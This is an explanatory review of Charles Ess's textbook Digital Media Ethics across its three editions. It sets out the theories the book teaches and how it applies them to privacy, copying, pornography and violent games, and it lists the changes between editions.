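# Charles Ess's textbook Digital Media Ethics: the 2009, 2014 and 2020 editions

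## What kind of textbook is it, and which ethical theories does it teach?

*Digital Media Ethics* is a university textbook by the philosopher Charles Ess on the moral problems that come with phones, social media, file copying, online pornography and video games. Polity Press published it in 2009, with revised editions in 2014 and 2020. Students learn several Western and non-Western theories of right and wrong and practise applying them to cases from ordinary digital life.

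Ess taught at Drury University in Missouri, spent time at the University of Aarhus in Denmark, and joined the Department of Media and Communication at the University of Oslo in 2012. From 2000 to 2005 he chaired the ethics committee of the Association of Internet Researchers, an international scholarly society. The committee's members came from eleven countries, and within two years they produced guidelines for studying people online. Ess (2014), in the second edition of *Digital Media Ethics*, cites this as a reason to hope that people from different moral traditions can agree on common norms. It is a fairly easy test, however, because the committee's members were all academics who wanted to do internet research.

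Ess writes for what he calls "the rest of us". In the preface to the third edition, Ess (2020) describes these readers as people who are neither technology professionals nor trained ethicists. Computer ethics at first concerned only a few philosophers and computer scientists, but as networked devices spread, nearly everyone came to face its problems. Following Aristotle and others, Ess assumes that his readers already have some capacity for moral judgement. Aristotle called this *phronēsis*, or practical judgement, the ability to see what a particular situation requires. Ess (2017), in an encyclopedia article also titled *Digital Media Ethics*, is blunter and rejects any suggestion that ordinary users are "ethical dopes". He points to the early users of Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, who worked out their own rules of good conduct with little or no help from philosophers.

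Such readers need practice. Someone tempted to download music illegally may consider that it is against the law, that a star won't miss the money, that a new band will miss it, and that there is a small chance of a ruinous fine. Each consideration appeals to a different principle, and Ess argues that no further rule determines which one should govern the case. People have to use judgement, which they learn by trying and failing, as they learn to skate. He concedes that this creates a difficulty, because beginners need good judgement before they have had the experience that forms it.

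Many ethics textbooks begin with the theories, but Ess puts them last, in chapter 6, after an introduction and four chapters on particular topics. He reports that he adopted this order after some years of teaching theory first, because his students learned better that way, though this is his own observation and not a measured comparison. Teachers who prefer the usual order can start with chapter 6. Ess recommends moving in a "circle", in which students learn two or three theories, apply them to a case, notice where the results clash with their own sense of the matter, and go back for another theory. The case studies come with many questions for discussion and writing, which repeatedly ask students to give reasons. In one exercise, students log everything they do with their devices for a day or a week and pick out the moral problems.

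In chapter 1 he also explains why digital media raise moral problems of their own. One reason is convergence, the merging of once separate media. Vinyl records and newspapers stored information in incompatible ways, and each had its own rules. Digital devices turn sound, text and pictures into the same binary code, so a single phone can take a photograph and publish it a moment later. Questions about publication then arise together with questions about consent to a photograph, on which Norwegian and American law differ. Digital information is also "greased", a word Ess takes from the philosopher James Moor, meaning that it spreads quickly to places its owner never meant it to reach. And because digital media are global and let people reply, users keep encountering the norms of other cultures.

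Ess thinks news reports often handle these problems badly. He warns against "moral panics", waves of alarm that journalists set off with a frightening and often sexual story about some new technology. Readers then feel they must either reject the technology or defend it wholesale. Ess grants that a panic sometimes leads to useful reform, but he objects that this either/or framing ends the discussion before anyone has looked at the details.

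### The theories

Ess introduces the theories through a small dilemma. You have promised to help a struggling friend study for tomorrow's exam, which counts for 40 percent of the grade in a course where you both need a good mark to keep your scholarships. As you leave, other friends call to invite you out for pizza and beer, and you have to decide what to do.

Most of Ess's students start adding up good and bad consequences, which leads them toward utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences for everyone affected. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who developed the theory, measured consequences in pleasure and pain. Some nineteenth-century economists proposed a unit, the "util", that would make a moral decision a matter of calculation. For a utilitarian, only outcomes count as reasons, so a promise matters because of what follows from breaking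 it.

Ess finds problems at every stage of the utilitarian calculation. Nobody has a scale for comparing an evening with friends against a broken promise, or can say how far ahead to count the consequences. Going out for pizza has the better result over a few hours, and studying for the exam does over a day. Over twenty years, the lost evening of study might turn out to have shaped two careers, though nobody can predict that far. The result also depends on whose pleasures and pains are counted. His starkest illustration is the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The bombs killed about 200,000 Japanese people, while an invasion would have killed an estimated 500,000 Allied soldiers, so at one util per life the bombing comes out 300,000 utils ahead. That figure no longer holds once fallout, environmental damage and harm to later generations are included. Ess's own arithmetic shows how easily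 people can be left out, since he mentions that an invasion would have killed at least as many Japanese soldiers as Allied ones but doesn't count them.

Deontology is the theory that some duties and rights hold even when breaking them would bring better results. The dilemma is simpler for a deontologist, because you promised, and a promise creates a duty to the other person. Some believers take their duties from divine command. In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant derived them from reason, using the categorical imperative, which requires us to act only on principles that could hold as laws for everyone.

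Ess explains Kant's example of a person who wants a loan but knows they can't repay it. The borrower's principle would be "when I need money, I will promise to repay it although I never shall". If everybody acted on this principle, lenders would laugh at such promises and nobody could get a loan by making one. The principle would defeat its own purpose, so the false promise is wrong however badly the borrower needs the money. In his 2017 article, Ess adds another of Kant's formulations, that we must treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means, and connects it with the modern belief in inalienable human rights.

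Deontology is strongest in cases where a majority would gain from enslaving a few, because a deontologist can reject slavery without weighing the gains against the harms, as a utilitarian must. The same strictness is a weakness when a lie would save a life. Many people think such a lie is right, and Ess leaves open whether deontologists can consistently allow exceptions like this. He notes that Kant was less strict about deception in his later works.

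The ethics of care, which Ess presents as part of feminist ethics, came out of a dispute in psychology. Lawrence Kohlberg had described moral development as progress towards abstract principles of justice, based on interviews only with men. Carol Gilligan, in *In a Different Voice* (1982), reported that women tended to approach moral problems differently. In one of Kohlberg's test cases, a man named Heinz cannot afford the medicine that would save his wife, and the pharmacist will not give it to him. The men weighed the pharmacist's property against the wife's life, while the women more often wanted to know about the people involved, such as whether the wife would want Heinz to risk prison for her and whether the pharmacist could let him pay over time.

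Someone who reasons from an ethics of care starts from relationships and the needs of particular people, and treats feelings as a guide to what matters. Ess admits two dangers in this approach. Claims about how women think can revive the stereotypes that kept women subordinate, although Gilligan denied claiming that biology fixes how women reason. People also care most for those close to them, so the theory could excuse indifference to whole populations elsewhere, which is a serious fault in an ethics for worldwide media.

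Virtue ethics concerns the character traits, built by practice, that make a good human life. The goal is lasting well-being or contentment, which the Greeks called *eudaimonia*. A virtue ethicist asks "what sort of person should I become?" and judges an act partly by whether it strengthens or damages a trait worth having. The central trait is practical judgement. Ess illustrates it with two figures from Plato's *Republic*, the ship's pilot and the physician, who can sense what is possible in their work and correct their own mistakes. He gives virtue ethics more weight with each new edition.

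Early in chapter 6, Ess says that every theory in the chapter has limits, but he doesn't raise the kind of objections to virtue ethics that he raises to utilitarianism. He comes closest when he admits that good judgement takes a lifetime to develop, which makes virtue ethics little help to someone who has to decide soon.

Confucian ethics is a Chinese tradition in which people become good by fulfilling their roles in relation to others, so a Confucian asks how to behave well as this woman's son or that student's teacher. Respect for parents and the proper observance of ritual count as reasons for acting because they train a person to become a *junzi*, an exemplary person. This training is long, and Confucius said that he set his heart on learning at fifteen but could not freely follow his heart without overstepping the bounds until he was seventy. Ess lists no weaknesses for this theory either,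 but in 2017 Ess describes filial piety as the honour and submission that a son owes to his father and, by extension, to teachers, the state and the emperor. A reader may wonder how far this allows a Confucian to disobey any of them.

African frameworks take up only a few paragraphs of the second edition. Ess concentrates on *ubuntu*, the idea that people are human through their relationships with others. On this view, a person's character is always developing, and it grows through taking part in the community. Whether an act helps or harms those relationships therefore counts for or against it. Ess cautions that not all African peoples use the word, and that African work on digital ethics was only beginning when he wrote.

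### The individual and the relational self

Ess thinks these theories diverge partly because they assume different views of what a person is. He illustrates two such views with images from Henry Rosemont, a scholar of Chinese philosophy. On the individual view, a person is like a peach, with a stone at the centre that stays the same while the flesh around it changes. On the relational view, a person is made up of relationships as an onion is made up of layers, and nothing remains once they are peeled away. Utilitarians and deontologists mostly assume the individual view, while Confucian and African thinkers assume the relational one. The ethics of care and virtue ethics also tend toward the relational view.

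If the self has a lasting core, then someone who committed a crime five years ago is still the same person and can be held responsible for it. The relational picture of the self fits harm that many people do together. Ess uses the term "distributed responsibility" for cases where designers, users and machines across a network all contribute to one act.

Ess suggests that the individual self developed in the West alongside writing, the Protestant Reformation and industrial wealth. In his account, electronic media are now drawing Westerners back towards a relational self, while people in parts of Asia are moving towards an individual one. The evidence is mostly correlational, so Ess hedges. He asks readers to treat every statement about a "culture" as a starting point with many exceptions, and he describes the two selves as differences of emphasis along a spectrum.

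### Monism, relativism and pluralism

Ess sets out three positions on which of these theories is right, a question that also arises between cultures. Ethical monism, which he also calls absolutism, holds that one set of norms is right for everyone everywhere. Monists usually assume too that they know exactly what those norms are, so anyone who disagrees is wrong. A monist can at least condemn Hitler without contradiction. But two monists who disagree about abortion can only condemn each other, and between cultures the same attitude leads one people to impose its practices on others.

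Ethical relativism is the view that norms are valid only for a given culture, time or person. Ess sees its appeal, because it encourages tolerance and seems true of some customs. Guests at a Swiss or German party shake hands with everyone before they leave, while Americans often hug, and neither is mistaken. But he thinks relativism fails as a general theory. Relativists tend to conclude that everybody ought to be tolerant, which is the kind of universal norm they deny. They also commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent when they argue that practices would differ from place to place if there were no universal norms, that practices do differ, and that there are therefore no universal norms. Ess compares this to finding a red packet in your pocket and deducing that you like strawberry gum, when cinnamon gum comes in red packets too.

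His remaining objection is that relativism paralyses judgement. If it were true, an outsider could neither praise Mother Teresa nor condemn Hitler. Here he draws on the philosopher Mary Midgley, who argued that cultures have never been isolated. They grew by borrowing from one another, and people who borrow have to judge what is worth taking.

These arguments against relativism vary in strength. The point about logic shows only that moral diversity doesn't prove relativism, not that relativism is false. The charge of contradiction applies only to relativists who say everyone should be tolerant. To make his case against relativism, Ess needs a better explanation of why practices differ, and he proposes ethical pluralism.

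Pluralism, the middle position, holds that cultures can interpret and apply shared norms differently. Ess's favourite illustration is the treatment of failing kidneys. By his account, well-insured Americans could get dialysis at any age, the British health service set an upper limit of 65 for subsidised treatment, and in one Arctic community in the early twentieth century, old people who could no longer contribute might choose to die. Ess sees all three as applications of one norm, the well-being of the community, at very different levels of wealth, whereas a relativist would see three unrelated moralities. The norm still excludes some practices, including genocide if "community" means humanity and not the tribe.

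Ess calls his version of pluralism *pros hen*, Greek for "towards one", and takes the idea from Aristotle. Aristotle's example was the word "healthy", which we apply to a diet, a complexion and a person in different senses that all refer to health. Cultural practices can likewise differ while pointing to a single norm. Pluralism also brings back practical judgement, since somebody has to decide what a shared norm requires in a given place. Ess does not expect it to settle every dispute, and in 2017 he allowed that the same person might sensibly be a monist about human trafficking and a relativist about greetings.

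### The Amanda Todd case

Ess opens the second and third editions with the case of Amanda Todd, a Canadian girl. When she was twelve, someone obtained intimate images of her over a webcam and circulated them. After she changed schools, he contacted her new friends on Facebook and sent the images again, to teachers and parents as well. Other pupils bullied her. She died by suicide in October 2012, aged fifteen, and strangers kept posting jokes about her. The hacker group Anonymous then published the name and address of a man it held responsible. It had apparently identified the wrong man, and he received death threats.

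In chapter 1 Ess asks students to say exactly what was wrong in this case. He suggests that powerful people exploited a vulnerable one, and that deontologists would add that she had a basic right to privacy, which she could not exercise online. He asks whether the jokes were wrong too or whether, as a utilitarian might argue, they must be tolerated for the sake of free speech. On the utilitarian view, the benefits of open discussion for everyone could outweigh one person's suffering. A right to privacy is supposed to rule out that trade-off. Ess leaves students to argue the question, then returns to the case when he discusses privacy and, in the second edition, online friendship.

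The following argument uses Ess's definitions but is not his. The utilitarian defence is weaker than it looks, because a rule against circulating such images of a child would barely restrict public debate and would prevent great harm. A utilitarian could therefore easily side with her. Many deontologists count free expression as a right too, so they must explain why privacy comes first. The dispute between privacy and free speech therefore does not correspond exactly to the dispute between the two theories.

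The ethics of care would focus on what she needed at each stage and which friends, parents or teachers could have provided it. It applies less well to the joke-tellers, who had no relationship with her. Virtue ethics fits them better, because a person who passes on a cruel joke is practising cruelty, whether or not the victim sees it. A Confucian would consider the duties of classmates and teachers, and would notice that her tormentor gained access to her by calling himself a "friend" while fulfilling none of a friend's duties. Ess quotes Archbishop Desmond Tutu's remark that a person with *ubuntu* is diminished when others are humiliated, which would give even bystanders a stake in the case. If responsibility is distributed, each person who forwarded an image bears some of it, although none of them caused the whole harm alone.

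The third edition of *Digital Media Ethics* adds that Dutch police later arrested a suspect, in January 2014, and that the man faced extradition to Canada after being convicted in the Netherlands of internet fraud and blackmail. Ess asks whether this changes the reader's opinion of what Anonymous did, and what we should think if the police had found nobody in seven years. He means this as an exercise in how far ahead a utilitarian has to look. We can go beyond Ess's question and add that a deontologist would not need to wait to see whether the police found someone, because the man Anonymous named had a right not to suffer for an unproven accusation.

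## How does the book apply these theories to privacy, copying, sex and violence?

### Privacy

In the second edition, Ess begins the chapter on privacy by asking students to look at the full source of an email, which is normally hidden. It often includes an IP address, the number that identifies a machine or mail server on the internet, and anyone can look up the number to get an approximate location. An IP address helped to expose the affair that led David Petraeus to resign as director of the CIA in 2012. Shops can learn more from what people buy. The American chain Target worked out from a high-school girl's shopping that she was probably pregnant and sent her coupons for baby clothes and cribs before anyone had told her father.

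Most people feel that a violation of privacy is wrong, but find it harder to say why. The philosopher Judith DeCew says we fear what others could do with our information, such as embarrassing us or damaging our credit. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, makes the stronger claim that "my information" is like "my body" and not like "my car", so taking it is closer to assault than to theft. Ess admits that this sounds exaggerated at first, but he finds it more plausible once so much of a person's life, from bank accounts to family photographs, is digital.

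Ess defends privacy mainly as a condition for autonomy, the ability to choose one's own values and live by them. He takes this argument partly from the computer ethicist Deborah Johnson. People need time and space away from others to work out what they believe, and without it they cannot become autonomous. Democratic debate depends on autonomous citizens, and modern political theorists justify democracy itself by the claim that people can govern themselves. A government that allows privacy to disappear therefore damages the basis of its own authority.

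In this argument, privacy is valuable because it supports democracy, although Ess reports that Americans also regard it as good in itself. If supporting democracy were its only value, we would need only as much privacy as a democracy requires, which might cover political opinions and private letters but not a record of someone's groceries.

Ess follows the legal scholar Dan Burk, who calls the European approach to privacy law deontological and the American one utilitarian. Under a 1995 directive, organisations in the EU had to tell people when they collected sensitive information about them, and people could correct it or refuse consent. Companies could send the data abroad only to countries with equal protection, which pushed other governments to adopt similar rules. The United States had federal rules for health records and some financial data, and left the rest to the states and to businesses.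 Americans who objected to data collection usually had to opt out, whereas organisations needed Europeans to opt in.

The European rules protect privacy even when doing so is expensive, while American lawmakers hoped that light regulation would keep costs down and make everyone richer. A utilitarian who also counted the harms of identity theft and the fear of being watched might well prefer the European rules. When the EU proposed that websites should ask before tracking their visitors, Google warned that this would "break the Internet", but Ess replies that the Internet still seems to be working.

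Ess begins the contrast with Thailand with a national identity card. The Thai government planned a "smart ID" that would record the holder's religion, blood group, marital status and taxes, and whether the holder was officially registered as poor. Ess has shown this list to students and teachers from several countries. Americans usually accept a name, address and date of birth but object to tax data. Danes quickly object to including religion. Norwegians are used to their government publishing everyone's tax records online each year, which Americans would find shocking. By his account, most Thais accepted the card, though some activists and academics strongly opposed it. These are informal observations from teaching, and he uses them to start a discussion.

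He then looks for reasons for the differences. He writes that in many Asian countries, privacy traditionally meant the family's privacy from the wider society, and a person who wanted to keep something from the family looked suspect. The Chinese word for privacy, *yinsi*, used to suggest a shameful secret. According to Burk, communities that live by *ubuntu* treat personal information as common to the group, and withholding it seems abnormal.

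Buddhists have a more elaborate argument against individual privacy. They hold that people are unhappy because they have desires they can't satisfy, and that these desires come from the illusion of having a separate self. A person who gets rid of this illusion will also be rid of the unhappiness, but privacy protects the illusion. In Japan's Pure Land tradition, believers may share their most shameful secrets to help dissolve the "private mind".

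The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom nevertheless defends a right to privacy on Buddhist grounds. The self may be an illusion in the end, but people still have to reach enlightenment through their own efforts, so Buddhists need some idea of the individual. Thais are also citizens of a young democracy and need protection to take part in it. The right he defends is more limited than the Western one because he gives more weight to the state and the community. He adds that people violate privacy out of greed, and that the lasting remedy is to cultivate compassion alongside legal protection.

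Ess concludes that American individual privacy and the older Thai privacy of the family are different interpretations of one value. As a pluralist, he thinks both can be right, because each people interprets that value according to its own view of what a person is. Hongladarom is important to this conclusion because he starts from premises that most Americans would reject and still arrives at a right to privacy they would recognise. In *East-West Perspectives on Privacy, Ethical Pluralism and Global Information Ethics*, Ess describes Hongladarom's argument as a synthesis of Thai Buddhism and Western virtue ethics.

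Attitudes to privacy are also changing in both Asia and the West. Chinese courts at first protected privacy only as part of a person's reputation, but by 2001 they recognised it as a separate right. Young people in Asia who now have their own bedrooms increasingly expect their parents to stay out. Many Westerners publish what their grandparents would have hidden, and Ess thinks they need an account of privacy that depends less on physical seclusion. He favours Helen Nissenbaum's, in which every setting has norms about what people may reveal there and where the information may go next. For example, a doctor who tells a patient's employer what the patient said does wrong, even though the patient spoke freely. This explains why Amanda Todd's tormentor violated her privacy again each time he sent the images to people at a new school, even though the images were already online.

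### Copying

Ess opens the chapter on copying with a CD in a shop. A friend knows how to disable the anti-theft tag, and you are short of money. Most students say that taking the disc would be wrong, yet many of them download music illegally. He sets out the argument they have to answer:

- Stealing a CD from a shop is wrong.
- Downloading an illegal copy is like stealing a CD from a shop.
- Therefore downloading an illegal copy is wrong.

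The argument depends on the comparison in the second line, and Ess asks students to look for morally relevant differences. An obvious one is that the shop no longer has the disc, while a musician whose song someone copies still has the song. This weakens the comparison but doesn't settle the case, because the musician may also have lost a sale.

Ess has noticed that students tend to judge shoplifting and downloading by different theories. They say shoplifting is wrong because stealing is simply wrong, but defend downloading because a rich star will never miss the money. Ess compares this to playing baseball by one set of rules and soccer by another, which involves no contradiction. But the students still need a reason for changing theories. If the star's wealth excuses downloading, it is hard to see why a large retailer's wealth doesn't excuse shoplifting.

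The chapter compares three ways of thinking about who may copy. The first is copyright, which Americans and Europeans justify differently, again according to Burk. American lawmakers give authors exclusive rights on the theory that people will create more if they expect to profit. Those rights are supposed to go no further than the public benefit requires, but Ess points out that the industries that profit from copyright do most of the lobbying for it. Europeans regard a work as an expression of its author's personality, so they protect it out of respect for the author, whether or not the public benefits.

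Copyleft is licensing that lets others copy and change a work, usually on condition that they pass on the same freedom. The programmer Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, listed four freedoms for users: to run a program for any purpose, to study and adapt it, to give copies to others, and to publish improvements. Supporters of "open source" software, who organised separately in 1998, wanted much the same practice but hoped to make it attractive to business. Ess contrasts copyright, as a property right to exclude others, with copyleft's right of access. His evidence that copyleft can work includes the Linux operating system and Wikipedia, which then had more than 22 million articles.

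He also discusses the Creative Commons licences, which let authors keep some rights and give up others, but his example is confusing because he names a licence that forbids commercial use and then quotes terms that allow it. For readers who want to license their own work, the licence's current text is a more reliable guide.

The third approach comes from Confucian tradition. Graduate students in Thailand once gave Ess a photocopy of an entire book on the philosophy of technology, with their names on a cover they had made. Ess took the gift, which an American lawyer would see as an infringement, as a mark of respect for him and for the book's author. He attributes the copying to Confucian influence as well as to the students' limited means. In that tradition people honour a classic by copying it, and a master writes to benefit others, so he should be glad to see his work spread.

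Ess describes a student who pays ten dollars for an album by a friend's struggling band and puts it on a file-sharing network, but he leaves the verdict to the class. Under the American justification, the verdict depends on whether tolerating such sharing would leave the public with less music. One upload makes little difference and might even win the band some fans, but if everybody did it, bands like this one could have trouble paying for a second album. The European justification doesn't require that estimate. Under it, the student wrongs the band even if their sales go up, because the album is their own expression and they haven't agreed to give it away.

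Someone who favours copyleft would first ask what licence the band chose. If the licence permits sharing, the student may upload the album, normally with credit. If it doesn't, copyleft gives the student no permission, because it depends on the author choosing to share. The student could still argue that the band ought to have chosen differently, but that would be a reason to talk to the band rather than to upload the album.

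The Confucian view of the upload is the least clear. The student may admire the music and want others to hear it, which resembles the Thai students' gift. But they gave theirs to a teacher they knew, while an upload to thousands of strangers doesn't express respect for anyone in particular. A Confucian would also ask what the student owes the musicians as a friend, and friends don't usually undermine each other's living. So a Confucian who is relaxed about copying books could still condemn this upload.

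The best argument for piracy in the chapter came from a student in a developing country, where imported CDs cost about ten dollars and pirated ones a dollar. Later, the price of legal copies fell to two dollars, and far more people could afford them. The student concluded that the pirates had broken a monopoly and made the market work. Many of the same buyers chose to pay full price for local bands. This is a good utilitarian argument if the facts are right, but it rests on one student's account, and prices can fall for other reasons.

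Ess also considers a deontological defence of piracy. Martin Luther King argued that people may disobey unjust laws, and some downloaders say that copyright is unjust because wealthy companies bought it from legislators. Ess asks how closely their position resembles King's. The resemblance seems slight to me in one important respect, since being denied free music is less serious than being denied equal standing, as people were under segregation. Virtue ethicists offer a more moderate criticism of copyright. Herman Tavani, another computer ethicist, treats information as a common good that exists to be shared, but he would still pay creators fairly.

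Ess asks whether pluralism could reconcile these approaches, as he thinks it does for privacy, but he doesn't answer. It would be harder with copying, because two countries can have different ideas of privacy without much friction, but a company that owns a song in one country wants to be paid for it in the other.

### Pornography

Ess prints the word "pornography" with an asterisk throughout chapter 5 to remind readers that they have to say what they mean by it. According to research he cites, people in India have applied the word to beauty pageants. In Indonesia, it has come up in laws about how women dress. Denmark became the first Western country to legalise pornography in 1969, and its respected newspapers print photographs of naked students running at a festival. Ess traces the stricter American attitude to the Puritans and to the Christian doctrine of original sin, which in Augustine's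 version cast suspicion on women and sexuality. Americans dominated the scholarly debate until recently, so he warns readers not to mistake American assumptions for universal ones.

Pornography varies so much that almost any opinion about it is true of some of it. An argument therefore has to begin with a particular kind. Ess chooses the free video sites that a British survey found to be the most visited. These sites mostly show women giving pleasure to heterosexual men.

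Ess applies utilitarianism to a British proposal that internet providers block pornographic sites unless a customer asks for access. One argument against blocking comes from John Stuart Mill, who defended free speech partly because censors may suppress something true. Filters would also cost money and annoy some customers. The argument for blocking is that pornography may harm women. Ess cites a 2010 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies) by Malamuth and two colleagues, which found that people who used more pornography were more likely to hold attitudes supporting violence against women. He also quotes a British member of parliament, Ann Coffey, who blamed online pornography for a "surge" in the groping of schoolgirls and said that about a third of sixth-form girls had been targets.

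This evidence is weaker than it appears. The meta-analysis measured attitudes, and people who already hold such attitudes may seek out pornography. Ess doesn't report how large the association was. Coffey's figure concerns how many girls boys had groped, and it doesn't show why they did it. Ess himself says that researchers still dispute the causal link and that nobody knows how to weigh a girl's safety against a customer's inconvenience. We still have to decide about the filter on the evidence available. I would add that the two harms are far from equal. If a filter prevented even a few assaults, most utilitarians would accept the inconvenience, so they mainly disagree about whether it would prevent any.

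Deontologists disagree about pornography. Critics appeal to Kant's rule against using people merely as means, and say that pornography shows women as "just meat". Defenders also appeal to respect for autonomy. They argue that people whose desires the majority despises, including many gay and transgender people, can use sexual material to find out who they are, and that amateurs who film themselves control how others see them. Ess suggests that which argument seems stronger often depends on the reader's culture. A Scandinavian feminist who thinks of sex as natural will more easily see pornography as liberating than an American Christian who associates sex with sin.

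Feminists divide along similar lines. Some recent feminists defend alternative pornography as a way for women to explore their own desires. Others, such as Naomi Wolf, worry that women have begun to judge their bodies by pornography's standards. Ess connects this with dating sites and social networks, where people present themselves like goods for sale. One small piece of evidence favours the critics. In 2003, Susan Herring and Anna Martinson studied a large pornography site to test the claim that it offered a liberating range of choices. They found a "dulling sameness" aimed mostly at straight men. This is evidence against the claim for commercial sites of the time, but the study didn't cover the alternative pornography that some feminists defend.

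The most original part of the chapter is an argument about embodiment from the philosopher Sara Ruddick's article "Better Sex" (1975). Ruddick uses phenomenology, the careful description of experience as we live it, to argue that we experience mind and body as one in our most intense moments. Someone absorbed in a sport, for example, doesn't feel like a mind operating a body. Sex can be like this too, although many people think of it as something that happens between bodies while the person is elsewhere, in the mind or soul. When partners do experience sex this way, each wants the other as this particular person. Ruddick calls this "complete sex". Partners who have it cannot regard each other as interchangeable, so it encourages respect, equality and love.

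Ruddick argues that complete sex is morally better than other kinds, not that the other kinds are wrong. Ess reports that many of his students like the argument because it explains why sleeping with somebody else during a relationship is a betrayal, which they believe without religious reasons. If sex involved only bodies, he says, it would be no more exclusive than shaking hands. A simpler explanation is that couples usually promise to be faithful, and breaking a promise is wrong whatever one thinks about minds and bodies.

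Ruddick's article does not discuss pornography directly, so Ess has to extend it. If watching people as interchangeable bodies trains us to see our partners that way, we have reason to be cautious, "perhaps very cautious", about watching. Virtue ethics also applies here, because it treats love as a skill that we improve or spoil by practice. The argument avoids the difficulty of adding up harms, but it still depends on whether watching does train us in this way. Viewers may keep what they see on a screen quite separate from how they treat real people, as readers of crime novels generally do with what they read.

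A case study at the end of the chapter covers the philosopher Litska Strikwerda's (2011) work on whether the law should ban child pornography made entirely with digital images, without abusing a child. Mill's harm principle, under which only harm to others justifies a ban, gives no ground for one. A paternalist could support a ban if the images led to abuse, but Strikwerda finds that the evidence does not show this. She still supports a ban, arguing from Ruddick that such images make inequality erotic and so go against the equality on which sexual morality depends. A difficulty with this argument is that it could also justify banning much adult pornography that is now legal, since Strikwerda says the images present women as inferior too.

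### Violence in games

In his 2017 encyclopedia article, Ess says that ethicists have reached fairly stable positions on privacy, copyright and pornography, but that violent content, including games, is "less well resolved". In the textbook's second edition, he begins his discussion of violence with mass killers journalists have linked to games. The students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 liked violent games, and Anders Behring Breivik, who killed dozens of young people in Norway in 2011, said he had used one partly as training. These cases alone show very little, because millions of people play the same games and hurt nobody. We would need to know whether players are more violent than similar people who don't play.

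A utilitarian has to weigh the pleasure, relaxation and any skills players gain from games, across a very large number of players, against any increase in aggression. Even an increase that is tiny for most players could matter a great deal if it led a few of them to serious violence. Ess says that defenders of games attack every new study that claims to find a causal link, and that they have some reason to, because such links are hard to demonstrate. He gives no figure for the size of the effect, so a student cannot complete the calculation from the book.

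Ess gives some reason to think that one figure would not be enough. In a 2011 survey of research, the psychologists Kaveri Subrahmanyam and David Šmahel report that the cooperation in large online role-playing games offsets some of their violence, and that some young people are more susceptible than others to aggressive content. An average over all games and players could therefore hide a real danger to a small group. That would favour advice to particular parents over a general ban, though a government can hardly write a law to fit each child's psychology. In 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled out one kind of general ban when it struck down, on free speech grounds, a Californian law against selling violent games to children.

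Ess uses a famous 1993 report by the journalist Julian Dibbell to test the usual reply to all such worries, that "it's only a game". In LambdaMOO, an online world made entirely of text, someone typed descriptions of sexual assaults on two other people's characters. There was no physical contact, but the people behind the characters felt violated enough to cry. To a deontologist this was clearly wrong, because those people had not consented. That argument helps much less with a game someone plays alone, where the victims are only software and have no rights to violate.

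For solitary games, the deontological argument has to concern what the game expresses about real people, and here Ess returns to the dispute over pornography. The reviewer Leigh Alexander objected that *RapeLay*, a Japanese game in which the player commits rape, relies on the fantasy that victims enjoy it. The writer Clarisse Thorn, also a feminist, values games as places where women can safely explore fantasies of submission, and points to some evidence that about a third of women have fantasies of rape. The two positions are compatible because a woman exercises her autonomy when she chooses to explore her own fantasy, and her choice doesn't support a game that presents men with a view of what women want. Ess adds a caution from Maria Bäcke, who interviewed women playing slaves in the online world *Second Life* and found that the role might affect them in ways they did not want.

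Ess takes his virtue-ethical analysis of violent games from Miguel Sicart's *The Ethics of Computer Games* (2009). Sicart regards players as moral agents who think about what they are doing as they play, so a violent game can give them practice in judgement. His hardest example is *Super Columbine Massacre RPG!*, in which the player takes the role of the two Columbine killers. Journalists saw the game as glorifying murder, but Sicart thinks it can make players consider what they are asked to do and how they feel about doing it.

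Ess condemns other games by the same test. In *Custer's Revenge*, the reward for overcoming the obstacles is raping a Native American woman who is tied up. Ess says nobody learns anything from this that would help them live well, and he thinks the same is probably true of *RapeLay*. Virtue ethics therefore lets him object to some games and not others, however bloody they are, without waiting for proof that players become criminals.

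But Sicart's argument shows only that players can reflect, not that they do. Someone who rushes to finish the Columbine game has practised very little judgement, while a thoughtful player might stop halfway through *Custer's Revenge* in disgust and learn from it. A parent using Sicart's test would have to talk to the child about the game.

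## What changed between the 2009, 2014 and 2020 editions?

Ess kept the same six-chapter plan in all three editions. Chapters 1, 3 and 6 never changed their titles. The other three changed like this, with chapter 5 listed by its subtitle:

| Chapter | 2009 | 2014 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Privacy in the Electronic Global Metropolis? | the same | Privacy in the (Post-)Digital Era? |
| 4 | Citizenship in the Global Metropolis | Friendship, Democracy, and Citizen Journalism | Friendship, Death Online, Slow/Fair Technology, and Democracy |
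| 5 | Digital Sex and Games | the same | Digital Sex, Sexbots and Games |

Polity published the first edition in April 2009. The second has a 2014 copyright date, which is the date to cite, although booksellers list the paperback under October 2013 and Ess dates the edition to 2012 in his preface to the third. The third came out in January 2020, by which time the book had grown from 256 pages to 333. It was still the newest edition on a bookseller's list in June 2026, and there is no sign that Polity has announced a fourth.

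### The second edition

When Ess reread the first edition to revise it, he found that many of its examples were out of date. The publisher's description of that edition mentions privacy on MySpace and the Danish newspaper cartoons of Muhammad. Ess was more struck by how far research on life online had moved in about five years.

Ess replaced the opening case with Amanda Todd's, partly because of the news and partly because of EU Kids Online, a 2011 survey in which young people named cyberbullying as their top concern. He also reports that only about 6 percent of the survey's respondents said they had been bullied online, compared with 19 percent offline.

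Ess already contrasted individual and relational selves in the first edition, but he uses the contrast throughout the second because, he says, people's assumptions about what a person is affect both their ethics and their politics. In the chapter on privacy, he uses the shift in those assumptions to explain why laws and attitudes have changed together.

The chapter on copying needed less work. Ess added the Pirate Party, which campaigns for looser copyright, and made room by cutting his discussion of the digital divide, the gap between people with and without access to digital technology. He also cut a discussion of how such technology could help poorer countries develop. He says this was "not an easy choice", since such gaps tend to widen. The cuts were a loss for a book with global ambitions, because cultural differences over privacy matter most to people who are already online.

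Chapter 4 is entirely new. The first edition's Chapter 4 was about citizenship in a connected world. According to CIRCA's *Charles Ess*, reading notes from a research group at the University of Alberta, it warned that communication technologies can have one culture's values built into them and so spread a kind of cultural imperialism. Ess still thought this important, but judged that social networks, citizen journalism and the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011 needed attention more urgently.

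Citizen journalists are people who happen to be at an event and post video or messages about it, which professional reporters then use as sources. They can do a journalist's work without the training. Ess therefore wants a hybrid ethics that adapts the professional rules to amateurs, and in the second edition he focuses on what citizen journalists must do for their work to serve democracy.

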